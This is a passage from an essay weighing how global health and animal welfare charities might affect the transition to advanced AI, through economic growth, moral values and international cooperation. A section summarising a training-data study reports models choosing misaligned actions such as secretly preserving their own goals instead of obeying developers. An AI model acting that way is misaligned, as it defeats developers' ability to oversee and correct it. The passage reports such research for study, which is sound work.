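Even if the stakes are 100 trillion lives, that alone does not put B ahead of A. The difference between them is

V(A) − V(B) = [D(A) − D(B)] + S × [w(A) × Δp(A) − w(B) × Δp(B)]

If both causes affected AI equally, A would rank higher because it directly saves 150 more lives. But with 100 trillion lives at stake, that advantage decides the order only if their effects on AI differ by less than 1.5 in a trillion. Effects of around one in a billion are very unlikely to be that close. With stakes this large, the order almost always depends on which cause does more for AI, and nobody can measure effects anywhere near that small.

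B leads in the example only because its invented effect on AI is three times A's. If B's true effect were 0.9 in a billion, B would be worth 90,050 lives and A would lead again. A would also lead if B had less than a one-in-three chance of taking effect in time. If effects on AI were proportional to direct benefits, as under Beckstead's rule of thumb, B's effect would be a quarter of A's and A would lead whatever the stakes.

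Once the stakes are large enough, making them larger does not change the ranking. Someone who thinks 10¹⁴ lives are at stake and someone who thinks 10²⁴ are should both put B ahead of A if they agree on how A and B affect AI. Karnofsky (2014) made much the same point in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*. He doubted that valuing the far future *enormously* should lead to different choices from merely valuing it *a lot*. He broadly accepted that most of the impact of giving may fall on future generations, but denied that this made reducing catastrophic risks the clear priority. He thought it might still be better to do something smaller and more certain, such as donating to GiveWell's top charities, and let the benefits spread. In his view, people who took solid opportunities to do good had a better record of improving the future than people who acted on speculative theories about it.

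Greaves and MacAskill's comparisons show how much depends on Δp. Assuming 100 trillion lives are at stake, they estimate that spending $100 on AI does as much good as saving 100 lives. For pandemic preparedness the figure is 0.02 lives, and for finding the remaining large asteroids it is 0.00003. Malaria nets directly save 0.025 lives per $100, so on these figures they do more good than either pandemic preparedness or asteroid detection. Estimates of Δp are also very uncertain, even for work aimed directly at preventing extinction. Those Tarsney collects for $1 million of spending range from 2 in 100 trillion to 1 in 10 million, a five-million-fold difference, and he warns against taking any of them too seriously.

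Greaves and MacAskill give no such estimate for the nets. They count the lives that nets save directly and set aside the long-run consequences. They allow that handing out nets might be the best way to improve the far future but think it unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best project for people today were also the best for people in a million years. But answering Hinchcliffe's question requires an estimate of Δp for both global health and animal welfare, and either cause could do much less than direct AI work and still do more than the other.

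## Effects through economic growth and health

The usual explanation of how a health programme could affect AI is economic growth. People who survive childhood, or who grow up without worms, work and earn more. A richer world pays for more research, which makes AI arrive sooner but also speeds up safety research. Prosperity may also change how people handle the transition, by making them more patient or more hurried. Much the same applies to programmes that raise incomes directly. In the 2013 discussion on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky guessed that better health was about as likely to lead to growth as growth was to lead to better health.

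The value of influencing AI through economic growth and health depends on whether faster growth makes a good transition more or less likely, and on how much of the growth reaches the places where people build AI. Most of the debate has been about the direction of the effect, but its size may be the bigger problem.

### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, used "FAI" for Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. He had grown up taking it for granted that growth was good, and he still thought this an excellent first approximation if technology was going to progress steadily. But he expected the future to depend on whether someone built Friendly AI before someone else built the unfriendly kind. In that race, he argued, growth helps the wrong side:

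1. Friendly AI needs a theory of how a system can keep its goals while it rewrites itself, and perhaps also a way to give it the right goals in the first place.
2. That work consists of long chains of insight, in which each step has to wait for the one before, so adding researchers does little to shorten it.
3. Builders of unfriendly AI can cobble a system together from many separate pieces, so extra researchers help them more. Extra computing power probably does too.
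4. Growth adds researchers and computers. It therefore brings unfriendly AI closer without speeding up safety work by as much.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe design needs 30 insights, which must come one after another and take a year each. An unsafe design needs 4,000 person-years of work, which any number of people can share. If 100 people work on the unsafe design, it takes 40 years, and the safe one is ready first. If economic growth raises their number to 200, the unsafe design is ready in 20 years, when the safe one still needs ten more insights.

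Yudkowsky said he would prefer a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. He accepted that economic growth would bring money and talented people to safety research, but he thought it would bring more of both to the rest of the AI field. He wanted to know whether a good person should seize or avoid any chance to speed up growth. He wasn't proposing that anyone try to slow the world economy, since he expected such efforts to achieve very little.

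Wei Dai, another commenter on AI safety, gave a version of the argument that doesn't need the distinction between serial and parallel work. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and that people now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases, only 100 of the 2,000 units for Friendly AI are done by then, so growth doesn't change which arrives first. But it removes about 65 years in which something might have changed the balance. Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of such a change was the effective altruism movement and related movements, which were growing faster than the economy. A commenter called this the best single argument that growth might be bad, but pointed out that the movement's growth probably depends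 partly on economic growth.

Part of this argument has held up, since companies did build today's AI with enormous amounts of computing power. But much safety research now consists of experiments on existing systems, and more people, money and computers speed up those experiments. If such research turns out to be enough, the claim that safety requires long chains of insight looks much weaker than it did in 2013. It still holds if safety depends on a theory that nobody has found.

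### The replies

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that the argument needs five claims to be true:

- The future depends mainly on which kind of AI people build.
- They will build it quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having the right theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty in finding that theory is the length of the chain.
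- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how far people do AI work in parallel.

Christiano gave none of these more than an even chance of being true, and he put the chance that all five are true below 1%. Even if they all were, he guessed that each year of 1% higher productivity might make the future only 0.002% worse, or 0.00002% after allowing for the 1% chance. He expected the benefit from a lower risk of war alone to be several orders of magnitude larger.

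Yudkowsky replied that one can make almost anything look improbable by breaking it into enough steps, including things that have already happened. Someone could list everything a moon landing supposedly required, give each item less than an even chance, leave out the alternative routes, and conclude that it was impossible. He thought Christiano had split one claim into two (the third and fourth) and included an irrelevant one (the second). He gave odds of at least 5 to 1 on the first claim, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 on the third and fourth combined, and at least 10 to 1 on the fifth. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives at least 50%.

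Christiano denied that he had committed a fallacy, saying that a specific causal path is unlikely and that most events that did happen were unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky seems right that the third and fourth claims overlap, but merging them does little to close the gap, since five 50% chances multiply to about 3% and four to about 6%. Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly disagreed about the individual claims, especially whether AI decides nearly everything that comes after. Someone who accepts Hinchcliffe's second premise agrees with Yudkowsky on that claim, and so would need to adjust Christiano's 1% before using it.

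Christiano also argued that growth helps because it mostly speeds up what people are trying to do, such as research, education and better government. It has less effect on wars and accidents, and none on ageing. If it sped up everything equally, the same events would happen sooner and the outcome wouldn't change. But if everyone becomes 1% more productive, there are fewer wars on the way to any given technology, and people get more education in a lifetime. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how any of these would save the world faster than computer science would destroy it. Christiano's example was a person deciding whether to switch on an AI or wait, who is more likely to decide correctly if they are well educated and their country isn't at war. Yudkowsky answered that faster growth would also make the decision come sooner, after fewer years of thought.

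Katja Grace, who later founded the research group AI Impacts, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth should make research less parallel. If the economy grows while the population stays about the same, each person gets more done in a lifetime. For researchers, this is like having more time, because one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, without a newcomer having to learn the subject from scratch.

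Her reply applies better to some charities than to others. It fits programmes that make people more productive. It fits malaria nets less well, because they mainly add people, and extra people can add to parallel work. Her reply also depends on growth helping researchers think, not just buy more computers.

Other commenters suggested that prosperity makes people easier to deal with. One wanted the first AGI to come from a society with a lot of trust and little scarcity. Another thought that voters in a stagnant democracy would take more technological risks to restore growth and listen less to people who urged caution. Yudkowsky objected that many rich people in fairly friendly countries did not support the policies he thought necessary. But he saw the many good effects of growth as the main reason to hope his conclusion was wrong. After the debate, he and Wei Dai were both less sure of the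 conclusion, though neither had given it up.

### Karnofsky's case for faster growth

A month later, Karnofsky (2013) argued in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk* that faster development improves humanity's chances of an extremely good future relative to its chances of one worse than the present. He was comparing slightly faster with slightly slower growth, and he allowed that people might be safer if development stopped altogether.

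For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, he argued that richer people have better tools and that growth does not make the danger worse. For dangers that people create, he argued that growth shortens the time between a danger and its remedy. Growth lets someone design a deadly virus sooner, but it also lets others contain it sooner. He also thought that much of the danger comes from risks nobody has yet imagined, and that general wealth and competence are the only preparation for them.

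Karnofsky made an exception for cases where people have identified a danger before the technology for it exists and have a promising plan that needs time. In those cases, he thought slower growth could be safer. He knew of no compelling examples, but Yudkowsky thought AI was one, and much of their disagreement depends on whether Yudkowsky was right. As of 2026, the danger is easier to identify than it was, but there is still no agreed plan that would be sure to succeed given another ten years.

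Both sides can cite the history of nuclear weapons. A reader of the blog pointed to the Doomsday Clock, a group of scientists' judgment of how near the world is to catastrophe, as a sign that the danger had not fallen. Karnofsky distrusted the clock because it implied that nuclear war was as likely in 2002 as in 1980. He believed that the risk had fallen a lot and that development was much of the reason. But even if he was right, people have had 80 years to learn to live with nuclear weapons, and they might not have that long to adapt to AI.

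### Models of growth and risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, turned the idea that growth brings safety into an economic model, which he later reworked with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with the hazard rate, the chance of a permanent catastrophe per unit of time. If one adds up the hazard rate over the whole future to get the total risk, then

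chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so faster growth reduces risk by shortening the time humanity spends at dangerous levels of technology. If a dangerous level carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 9.5% over 50 years, but about 4.9% if faster growth cuts that time to 25 years. If no later level is ever safe, catastrophe is certain in the long run however fast the economy grows. Stopping growth doesn't help either, because the risk at the present level would then continue for ever.

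Their second model explains why later stages might be safer. A planner chooses *x*, a number between 0 and 1, which is the share of possible consumption that society actually takes. A lower *x* means giving up some consumption to make life safer, for instance by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. With technology at level *A*,

consumption = A × x

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1

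Better technology makes life more dangerous if *x* stays the same, but it also lets people be safer without consuming less. If α = 1 and β = 2, then when technology doubles, the planner can halve *x*, which keeps consumption the same and halves the hazard rate. Richer people are also more willing to reduce *x*, since extra consumption means less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard rate can therefore rise at first, while people are poor and value extra consumption more, and fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the Kuznets curve in economics, which rises and then falls as countries get richer.

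In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, there is no trade-off between prosperity and survival.

This favours health programmes only if the AI transition behaves like the model, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does. One, from the 2024 paper, is that the simple result holds only if growth speeds up everything that affects risk by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example, almost exactly the case Yudkowsky was worried about, in which safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. The total risk can then go from finite to infinite, which reduces the chance of survival to zero.

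They also distinguish the risk of being at a given level of technology from the risk of reaching it. If each new invention is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, faster growth makes the experiments happen sooner but doesn't change the chance of surviving them. AI looks more like this than nuclear weapons do, since the main fear is the creation of the first system that people cannot control. In their model of this kind of risk, a good policy response makes it more likely that faster growth helps, but the overall effect remains ambiguous.

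The time scale is another difficulty. Under Aschenbrenner's original post, the commenter riceissa asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI usually look 20 to 100 years ahead. Over the first hundred years, faster growth seemed to *raise* the risk of extinction. The commenter also asked about Wei Dai's argument that slower growth gives people more time to work on safety. Another reader, defending the model, agreed that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years "the long-term benefits never materialise", though he added that the curve would be shorter if growth were much faster. On the timelines that make Hinchcliffe's argument interesting, then, AI would settle the outcome before people got past the dangerous half of the curve.

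Carl Shulman's more basic objection is that the model treats spending on safety as a decision that all of humanity makes together. He pointed out that such a humanity would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak. Real countries and companies take risks because they are afraid of losing to one another, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Politicians think about the next election, and even the largest country bears only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. AI developers are under this kind of pressure now, and the model doesn't account for it.

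Later work gives some support to both sides. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares Aschenbrenner's model with one by the economist Charles Jones, in which growth isn't bad but is less valuable than safety and competes with it for inventors. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's early model, found that equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn the model's conclusions. According to the critique, it still holds that people care more about preserving their future as they get richer, so the best level of spending on safety rises.

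In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model transformative AI directly and find that a rational decision-maker representing everyone would spend heavily on reducing the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. They consider present safety efforts vastly insufficient. If they are right, the world is already rich enough to justify spending much more on safety than it does, and making it slightly richer may not help much.

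### How much a health programme can change

Even if economic growth affects the odds that transformative AI goes well, a health programme in a poor country would change those odds through growth only if it produced lasting growth and that growth affected AI development.

The best long-run evidence on health comes from a trial in Kenya. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, followed children whose schools had received deworming drugs at different times, in an order set by the experiment, so that some children had two to three more years of treatment than others. Up to 20 years later, those treated for longer consumed 14% more, earned 13% more per hour and worked 9% more hours outside farming. Most of the gains went to men and to those who had been older when treated.

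Cash grants can raise incomes faster, but the gains can fade. *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020) studied a programme in Uganda that gave groups of young people about $400 each to start skilled trades. The grants had raised earnings by 38% after four years, but after nine years the people without grants had caught up in earnings and consumption.

The longer-lasting of the two effects therefore has the worse timing. A deworming programme that starts in 2026 would have much of its effect on earnings in the 2040s, about when a child saved by a bed net would start work. The cash would have its effect by 2030, but that effect might be gone by 2035. The outcome most relevant to AI that either trial measured was a move out of farming.

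The dollar amounts are also small. Shulman once calculated that average world income was about 28 times that of people who receive money from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor households. Those recipients had about $430 a year each, after adjusting for local prices. A 14% rise is worth about $60 a year to a recipient and about $1,700 to the average person. The welfare gain may be similar, because people benefit roughly in proportion to the percentage change in their income, but research budgets depend on dollars. Because its recipients have so little, a programme can do an unusual amount of direct good per dollar while adding hardly anything to world output.

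Toby Ord argued in the GiveWell discussion that an untargeted increase in wealth would have to be very large to make much difference, because world output was then about $70 trillion a year. He also called attempts to raise growth in poor countries the main failure in the history of aid, in contrast to the success of health programmes. Karnofsky thought the evidence on growth was inconclusive, because countries with more obstacles to growth tend to attract more aid.

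Little of the extra output would go towards AI in any case. The poorest countries tend to spend a small fraction of one percent of their income on research, while most rich countries spend more than 1.5%. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States and China. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought growth in the poorest countries was good because it helps people while adding almost nothing to research.

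Christiano's figures can be used to estimate the harm if Yudkowsky was right. Christiano thought that an extra 1% of world output for one year, then $700 billion, would make the future 0.00002% worse. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that is 20 million lives lost, or one for every $35,000 of extra output. At Yudkowsky's odds of about 50%, it is one for every $700. The table shows how many lives would be lost through the effect of extra output on AI if someone saved by a malaria net produced $10,000 over a lifetime.

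| Chance that Yudkowsky's argument is right | All output counts equally | Output in poor countries counts for a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Christiano) | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| 50% (Yudkowsky's odds) | 14 | 0.14 |

The hundredth is a guess, but probably a generous one. On that assumption, saving the life is clearly worthwhile even at Yudkowsky's odds, and the delay before a child starts work reduces the harm further. But if 10²⁴ lives are at stake, every figure in the table is ten billion times larger, and the effect on AI outweighs the life saved in all four cases. Someone who counts that many lives has to decide whether growth is good or bad for the transition, even though a net produces very little of it.

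The donation itself may affect AI more than the growth it produces. Alexander Gabriel, a reader of the GiveWell blog, noticed that GiveWell's recommended charities move money from countries that do most of the world's research to countries that do almost none. He couldn't think of a better legal way to encourage development while slowing technology. In the table's terms, a $4,000 donation for nets takes that amount out of a rich economy and adds $10,000 of output that counts for a hundredth as much, or $100. The donation would then slow AI about 40 times as much as the saved person's work would speed it up. This assumes that the donor would otherwise have spent the money at home and that none of it returns to rich countries through purchases of nets. Karnofsky thought Gabriel was probably right to some degree, but considered the effect harmful because he believed that innovation does more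 good than harm.

Yudkowsky would count slower growth as a benefit. This disagreement about growth also affects Hinchcliffe's comparison of global health with animal welfare. A campaign for hens that pays its staff in a rich country keeps more of the donor's money in an economy that does research, but it may also slow growth a little by raising food prices. Anyone who thinks growth makes the transition safer should count the salaries in the campaign's favour and the food prices against it, and anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky should do the opposite. Health programmes may also affect AI by making poor countries more stable, but that depends more on politics than on output. If output were all that mattered, it would be better to save lives in rich countries, a conclusion many people reject on moral grounds.

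## Effects through moral values, with animal welfare as the main case

A campaign to get hens out of cages hardly changes world output. If it has much effect on AI, that is probably because it changes what people care about, and later what AI systems are built to care about. Hinchcliffe counted a wider moral circle in animal welfare's favour but didn't explain how sympathy for hens would get from a campaign into an AI system. It would have to happen roughly like this:

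1. A campaign changes public opinion, the law or what people publish, and the change would not have happened anyway.
2. The change reaches AI developers. Either the new text ends up in the data they use for training, or customers and governments ask them for systems that treat animals better.
3. Their AI systems behave differently, and the rest of the training doesn't undo the difference.
4. Developers pass the values on to later and far more capable systems, where they persist (the lock-in discussed earlier).
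5. The values of those systems affect something important, and for the better.

All this matters only to someone who counts the treatment of animals and other non-human minds as part of a good transition. If a good transition means only that AI does what its makers want, changing what they want doesn't make a good transition more likely.

### Anthis's case for a wider moral circle

Jacy Reese Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral concern spreads. His *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018) compares two ways to improve the far future. One is AI alignment, which he treats mostly as a way to prevent extinction. The other is moral circle expansion, which means increasing people's concern for sentient beings (those that can feel) who now get little of it. He tentatively prefers moral circle expansion.

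His main reason is that he doesn't expect the far future to be very good. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and he expects this to continue, whether for labour, experiments, entertainment or threats. He worries more about "artificial/small/weird minds" than about factory farms, which he thinks are too inefficient to last. One such mind might be a program that mines asteroids and can suffer but has no face to show its suffering. If the good and bad in the future nearly cancel out, preventing extinction does little good on average, while better treatment of such minds could do a lot.

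If the best future is worth 100, the worst −100 and extinction 0, then preventing extinction gains at most 100, while turning the worst future into the best gains 200. Anthis makes this comparison but gives it little weight, because a factor of two is small when causes often seem to differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. He relies more on the neglectedness of moral circle expansion. His institute was the only organisation he knew of in effective altruism that worked explicitly on it, while several worked on alignment. He expects the imbalance to continue, since people have a selfish reason to want AI that obeys them.

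The neglectedness argument depends on what one counts. Anthis reports that the top-recommended animal charities and their evaluator together had about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the roughly $6.6 million spent on alignment. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, asked whether much of moral philosophy and social activism should count too. Anthis also concedes that technical research is probably easier than changing society, which he considers the strongest argument against his position. He describes his views on all this as mostly intuitions. Anthis and Paez (2021) later published a peer-reviewed version of the case, *Moral circle expansion*.

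Another commenter doubted that such work would often be decisive. It would seem to be decisive only if argument could persuade AI's creators to care about more beings, but they didn't want to be persuaded and built an AI that respected this reluctance. Someone might want to keep believing in the Bible whatever the arguments, but the commenter found that attitude implausible about the moral circle, especially if the AI follows "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that it should do what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Anthis's post had suggested that current moral views would probably matter even then. The objection is also weaker if developers simply train AI to suit today's customers and never build one that reflects on their behalf.

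### How language models treat animals

Anthis wrote before chatbots such as ChatGPT made the connection between public attitudes and AI much more direct. The language models behind these chatbots learn from human writing, so one would expect them to pick up human attitudes to animals. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that express speciesism, or discrimination by species. A typical statement praises a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

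The models labelled 49% of the statements about fur as wrong, compared with 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat. This roughly matches Western norms, since many places ban or tightly regulate fur while most people accept meat. In a separate test, researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models approved or raised no objection 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

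Comparisons with people gave mixed results. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher means more speciesist, American adults averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. But when only one of two sinking boats could be saved, the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. The models and people also chose whether a human or a chimpanzee should get a life-saving medicine. All seven models tested were indifferent when the two had equal cognitive capacities, and five favoured the chimpanzee when it had the greater capacities. The human participants favoured the human in both cases.

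According to Jotautaitė and colleagues, AnimalHarmBench (Kanepajs et al., 2025) tests the risk that a model's answers lead to animal harm, using questions from Reddit and synthetic questions.

The speciesism results fit the idea that models absorb the attitudes of the society around them, including its views on which animals matter. The results don't establish whether those attitudes come from the text the models were first trained on or from the developers' later training. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently, but the newer models tested were not consistently less speciesist. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judged 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements to be wrong. If that pattern continues, advocates can't rely on general progress in AI to improve how models regard animals, and will have more to do themselves.

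### Whether added text changes a model

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings to turn it into an assistant. Values from public writing would enter the model mostly in pretraining and would have to persist through post-training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that values in training text can influence a model's values, although they studied values about AI's own behaviour, not animals. They trained small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), varying only the text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action, such as obeying its developers or secretly preserving its own goals.

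The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding artificial documents about AIs behaving well, equal to about 1% of the data, cut this to 9%. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After both models went through the same post-training, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

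The effect on animals looks less durable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 artificial documents favourable to animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then took a 26-question test, which another AI graded on points such as whether the answer considered the animals' interests or offered a less harmful option. Finally, the researchers trained both copies further on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

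| Further training | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage fell from 36 points to 6, and then to almost nothing. The initial gap is also hard to interpret, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The second copy also improved by 11 points during training unrelated to animals, so the test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The abstract reports that the advantage disappears, but elsewhere the paper calls the improvement robust.

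In a separate comparison, a model trained on documents about animals showed more compassion towards *humans* than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference persisted after further training. This suggests that concern for one group may spread to another. But the researchers ran many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, and they hadn't checked the AI grader against human experts.

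Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain why their effect faded and the one Tice and colleagues found did not. They trained a model on the documents after it was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues did so before. The amount of text may also matter, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens of relevant text and Tice and colleagues used more than 5 billion.

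### From a training run to a campaign for hens

Unlike campaigners, the researchers in both experiments controlled what the model was trained on and when. If a newspaper article is about 1,000 tokens long, 1% of a 550-billion-token collection is 5.5 million articles. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in roughly the last tenth of training, but that still took about 500 million tokens, or half a million articles. A campaign that generated 500 articles would supply a thousandth of that, and nobody would hold them back until the end of training.

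The articles would also be about the wrong subject, because they would cover topics such as battery cages rather than how an AI should behave. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents claiming AI assistants naturally feel for animals worked better than documents that favoured animals without mentioning AI.

Ordinary writing has some influence on models when there is enough of it. When Tice and colleagues removed most of the text about AI from the pretraining data, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. But their filter flagged about 9% of the data, far more text than any single campaign produces, though decades of campaigning together might produce that much. The models' answers are harsher on fur than on leather, even though both involve killing animals for their skins. This difference may come from the long campaign against fur. Or people may have disliked fur more to begin with, which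 would explain both the campaign's success and the models' answers.

Campaigns might influence AI more effectively by putting pressure on developers. A company that decides its models should consider animals can write this into its training guidelines, and one such decision could affect a model more than thousands of articles. Neither experiment tested whether cage-free campaigns make such decisions more likely.

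### Whether the values would last

In 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West reviewed what transformative AI might mean for animal welfare work, at the request of the charity Anima International. They spent two or three days on the review and describe it as rough notes. They distinguish a fairly normal era, in which today's assumptions mostly hold, from a transformed era, in which AI has upended almost everything. They think advocates should count only what a project achieves in the normal era, unless they have a specific reason to expect its effects to last into the transformed era.

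This greatly reduces the direct benefit of some campaigns. One estimate for Anima's work in Poland assumed that companies' welfare pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West make a rough allowance for AI and get nine years. The direct benefit of a hen campaign (*D* in the earlier formula) might then be only about a quarter of what its supporters thought, while the benefit of a malaria net that lasts three years falls much less.

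A reader listed six kinds of future for 2050, from one without any physical humans to one without AGI, and thought McDonald's might still honour its cage-free pledge in three of them. Someone replied that even futures that sound fairly normal will probably be stranger than people imagine. Vaintrob and West claim only that advocates shouldn't assume the pledges will keep their value, not that companies will drop them.

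For the normal era, Vaintrob and West recommend using AI in existing campaigns and raising money from people who have invested in AI. They advise against campaigning over precision livestock farming, the use of sensors and software to manage farm animals, because the campaigns being considered would take years to produce results. For the transformed era, they mainly suggest looking for ways to prevent bad practices from becoming permanent. For instance, American law requires the government to buy surplus farm products. If AI enforced a rule like that, farms might keep running after everyone had stopped eating meat. Stopping such a law is ordinary political work, which animal groups know how to do, but Vaintrob and West knew of no concrete opportunity and had not looked for long.

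They have mixed feelings about trying to give AI systems better values. The values given to today's models might last if developers keep reusing the same guidelines or use current models to generate training data for later ones. Either route could easily fail, because a company might change its methods or drop a value that annoys customers, such as one that makes a model refuse to explain how to cook veal. Competition could also matter more than values, just as a farmer who comes to care about his animals still has to sell at the market price.

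Well-meant efforts to give AI animal-friendly values could even do harm. An AI with firm beliefs about how people should treat hens might keep farming going in some "humane" form when it would otherwise have died out. Vaintrob and West therefore prefer general values to specific rules. They also reject justifying a project by its tiny chance of helping an enormous number of future animals, because the chance of harming them may be just as large. This objection directly challenges Hinchcliffe's argument. If an animal-friendly value has a 55% chance of making things better and a 45% chance of making them equally worse, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if the improvement were certain.

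### Backlash, digital minds and cheaper routes

Hinchcliffe's worry about food prices applies only to some campaigns. Higher welfare standards for hens may make eggs more expensive, but persuading an AI company to write "sentient beings" instead of "humans" in its guidelines does not. Anthis worries more about campaigns that backfire, such as a confrontational protest that puts people off animal rights.

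Hostile text might do less damage than feared. When Tice and colleagues added documents about AIs behaving badly throughout training, misaligned choices rose by only 6 points, whereas documents about AIs behaving well reduced them by 36. But they did find a lasting increase when they added the bad examples late in training, and these results may not apply to arguments about hens. A political backlash seems more dangerous. If farmers who felt threatened by a campaign won permanent legal protection for traditional farming, the campaign would have helped cause the kind of lock-in that Vaintrob and West want to prevent.

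Another objection is that concern for chickens may never extend to digital minds. If most future suffering is digital, as Anthis's worry about strange minds suggests, a campaign for hens helps only if sympathy spreads to those minds. The experimental evidence is mixed. Training one model on animal-related data increased its compassion for humans, but models that refuse to discuss eating a dog will discuss eating a pig. The chimpanzee results suggest that models may give more weight to a being's intelligence than to its species, though the study's emphasis on intelligence may have encouraged those answers. Such a weighting could be good for intelligent digital minds, but it would be bad for chickens and for simple programs that can suffer.

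People also disagree about which animals to start with. One commenter on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* argued that factory farming resembles a future dystopia much more than wild animal suffering does. Vaintrob and West would focus on wild animals, because they expect farmed animals to become obsolete and think animals will survive mainly where people are fond of them. The forum post *Animals in AI-transformed futures* treats the idea that AI might keep human values but wrongly favour certain animals as one of the weakest steps in the argument.

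Shaping AI directly also looks much cheaper than changing public opinion first. An AI model can write 3,000 documents quickly, and a few companies decide how the most capable systems behave. *Animals in AI-transformed futures* suggests building the credibility of animal welfare in technology circles, which would skip several steps of the route. Public opinion still matters if it makes a company more willing to adopt such values, or less willing to drop them when customers complain. But someone who cares only about AI's values would probably do better to fund work on them directly than to fund a cage-free campaign.

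Hinchcliffe, however, compared animal welfare with global health. Malaria nets have no obvious effect on how AI treats non-human minds, so even a weak effect from animal welfare work would put it ahead on this route, provided it does more good than harm.

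## Effects through international cooperation and the prevention of other disasters

Hinchcliffe assumed that whether AI goes well depends on states' ability to coordinate. Coordination matters because of much the same fear of losing to a rival that Shulman found missing from the growth model. Suppose two countries are each close to building a system they may not be able to control. Another year of testing would make disaster much less likely, but a country that waits alone could fall behind. Both might prefer that both wait, but neither will unless they can agree to it and each can check that the other keeps its word.

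Governments are probably worse at managing AI during a crisis. A war or a pandemic takes up ministers' time and makes them less willing to make sacrifices now for safety later. Anything that prevents such crises, or gives countries practice in keeping agreements, might therefore help with AI. That could include work on health, climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and democracy. How much each helps depends partly on which governments it affects.

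### Whose agreement matters

The United States and China matter most, because nearly all the companies that build the most capable systems are there. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). At their September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions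 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These are real agreements, but they don't solve the problem of two countries that each want to wait. An alert system helps once something has gone wrong, but nothing announced so far would let either country check that the other had paused. The rivalry also continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

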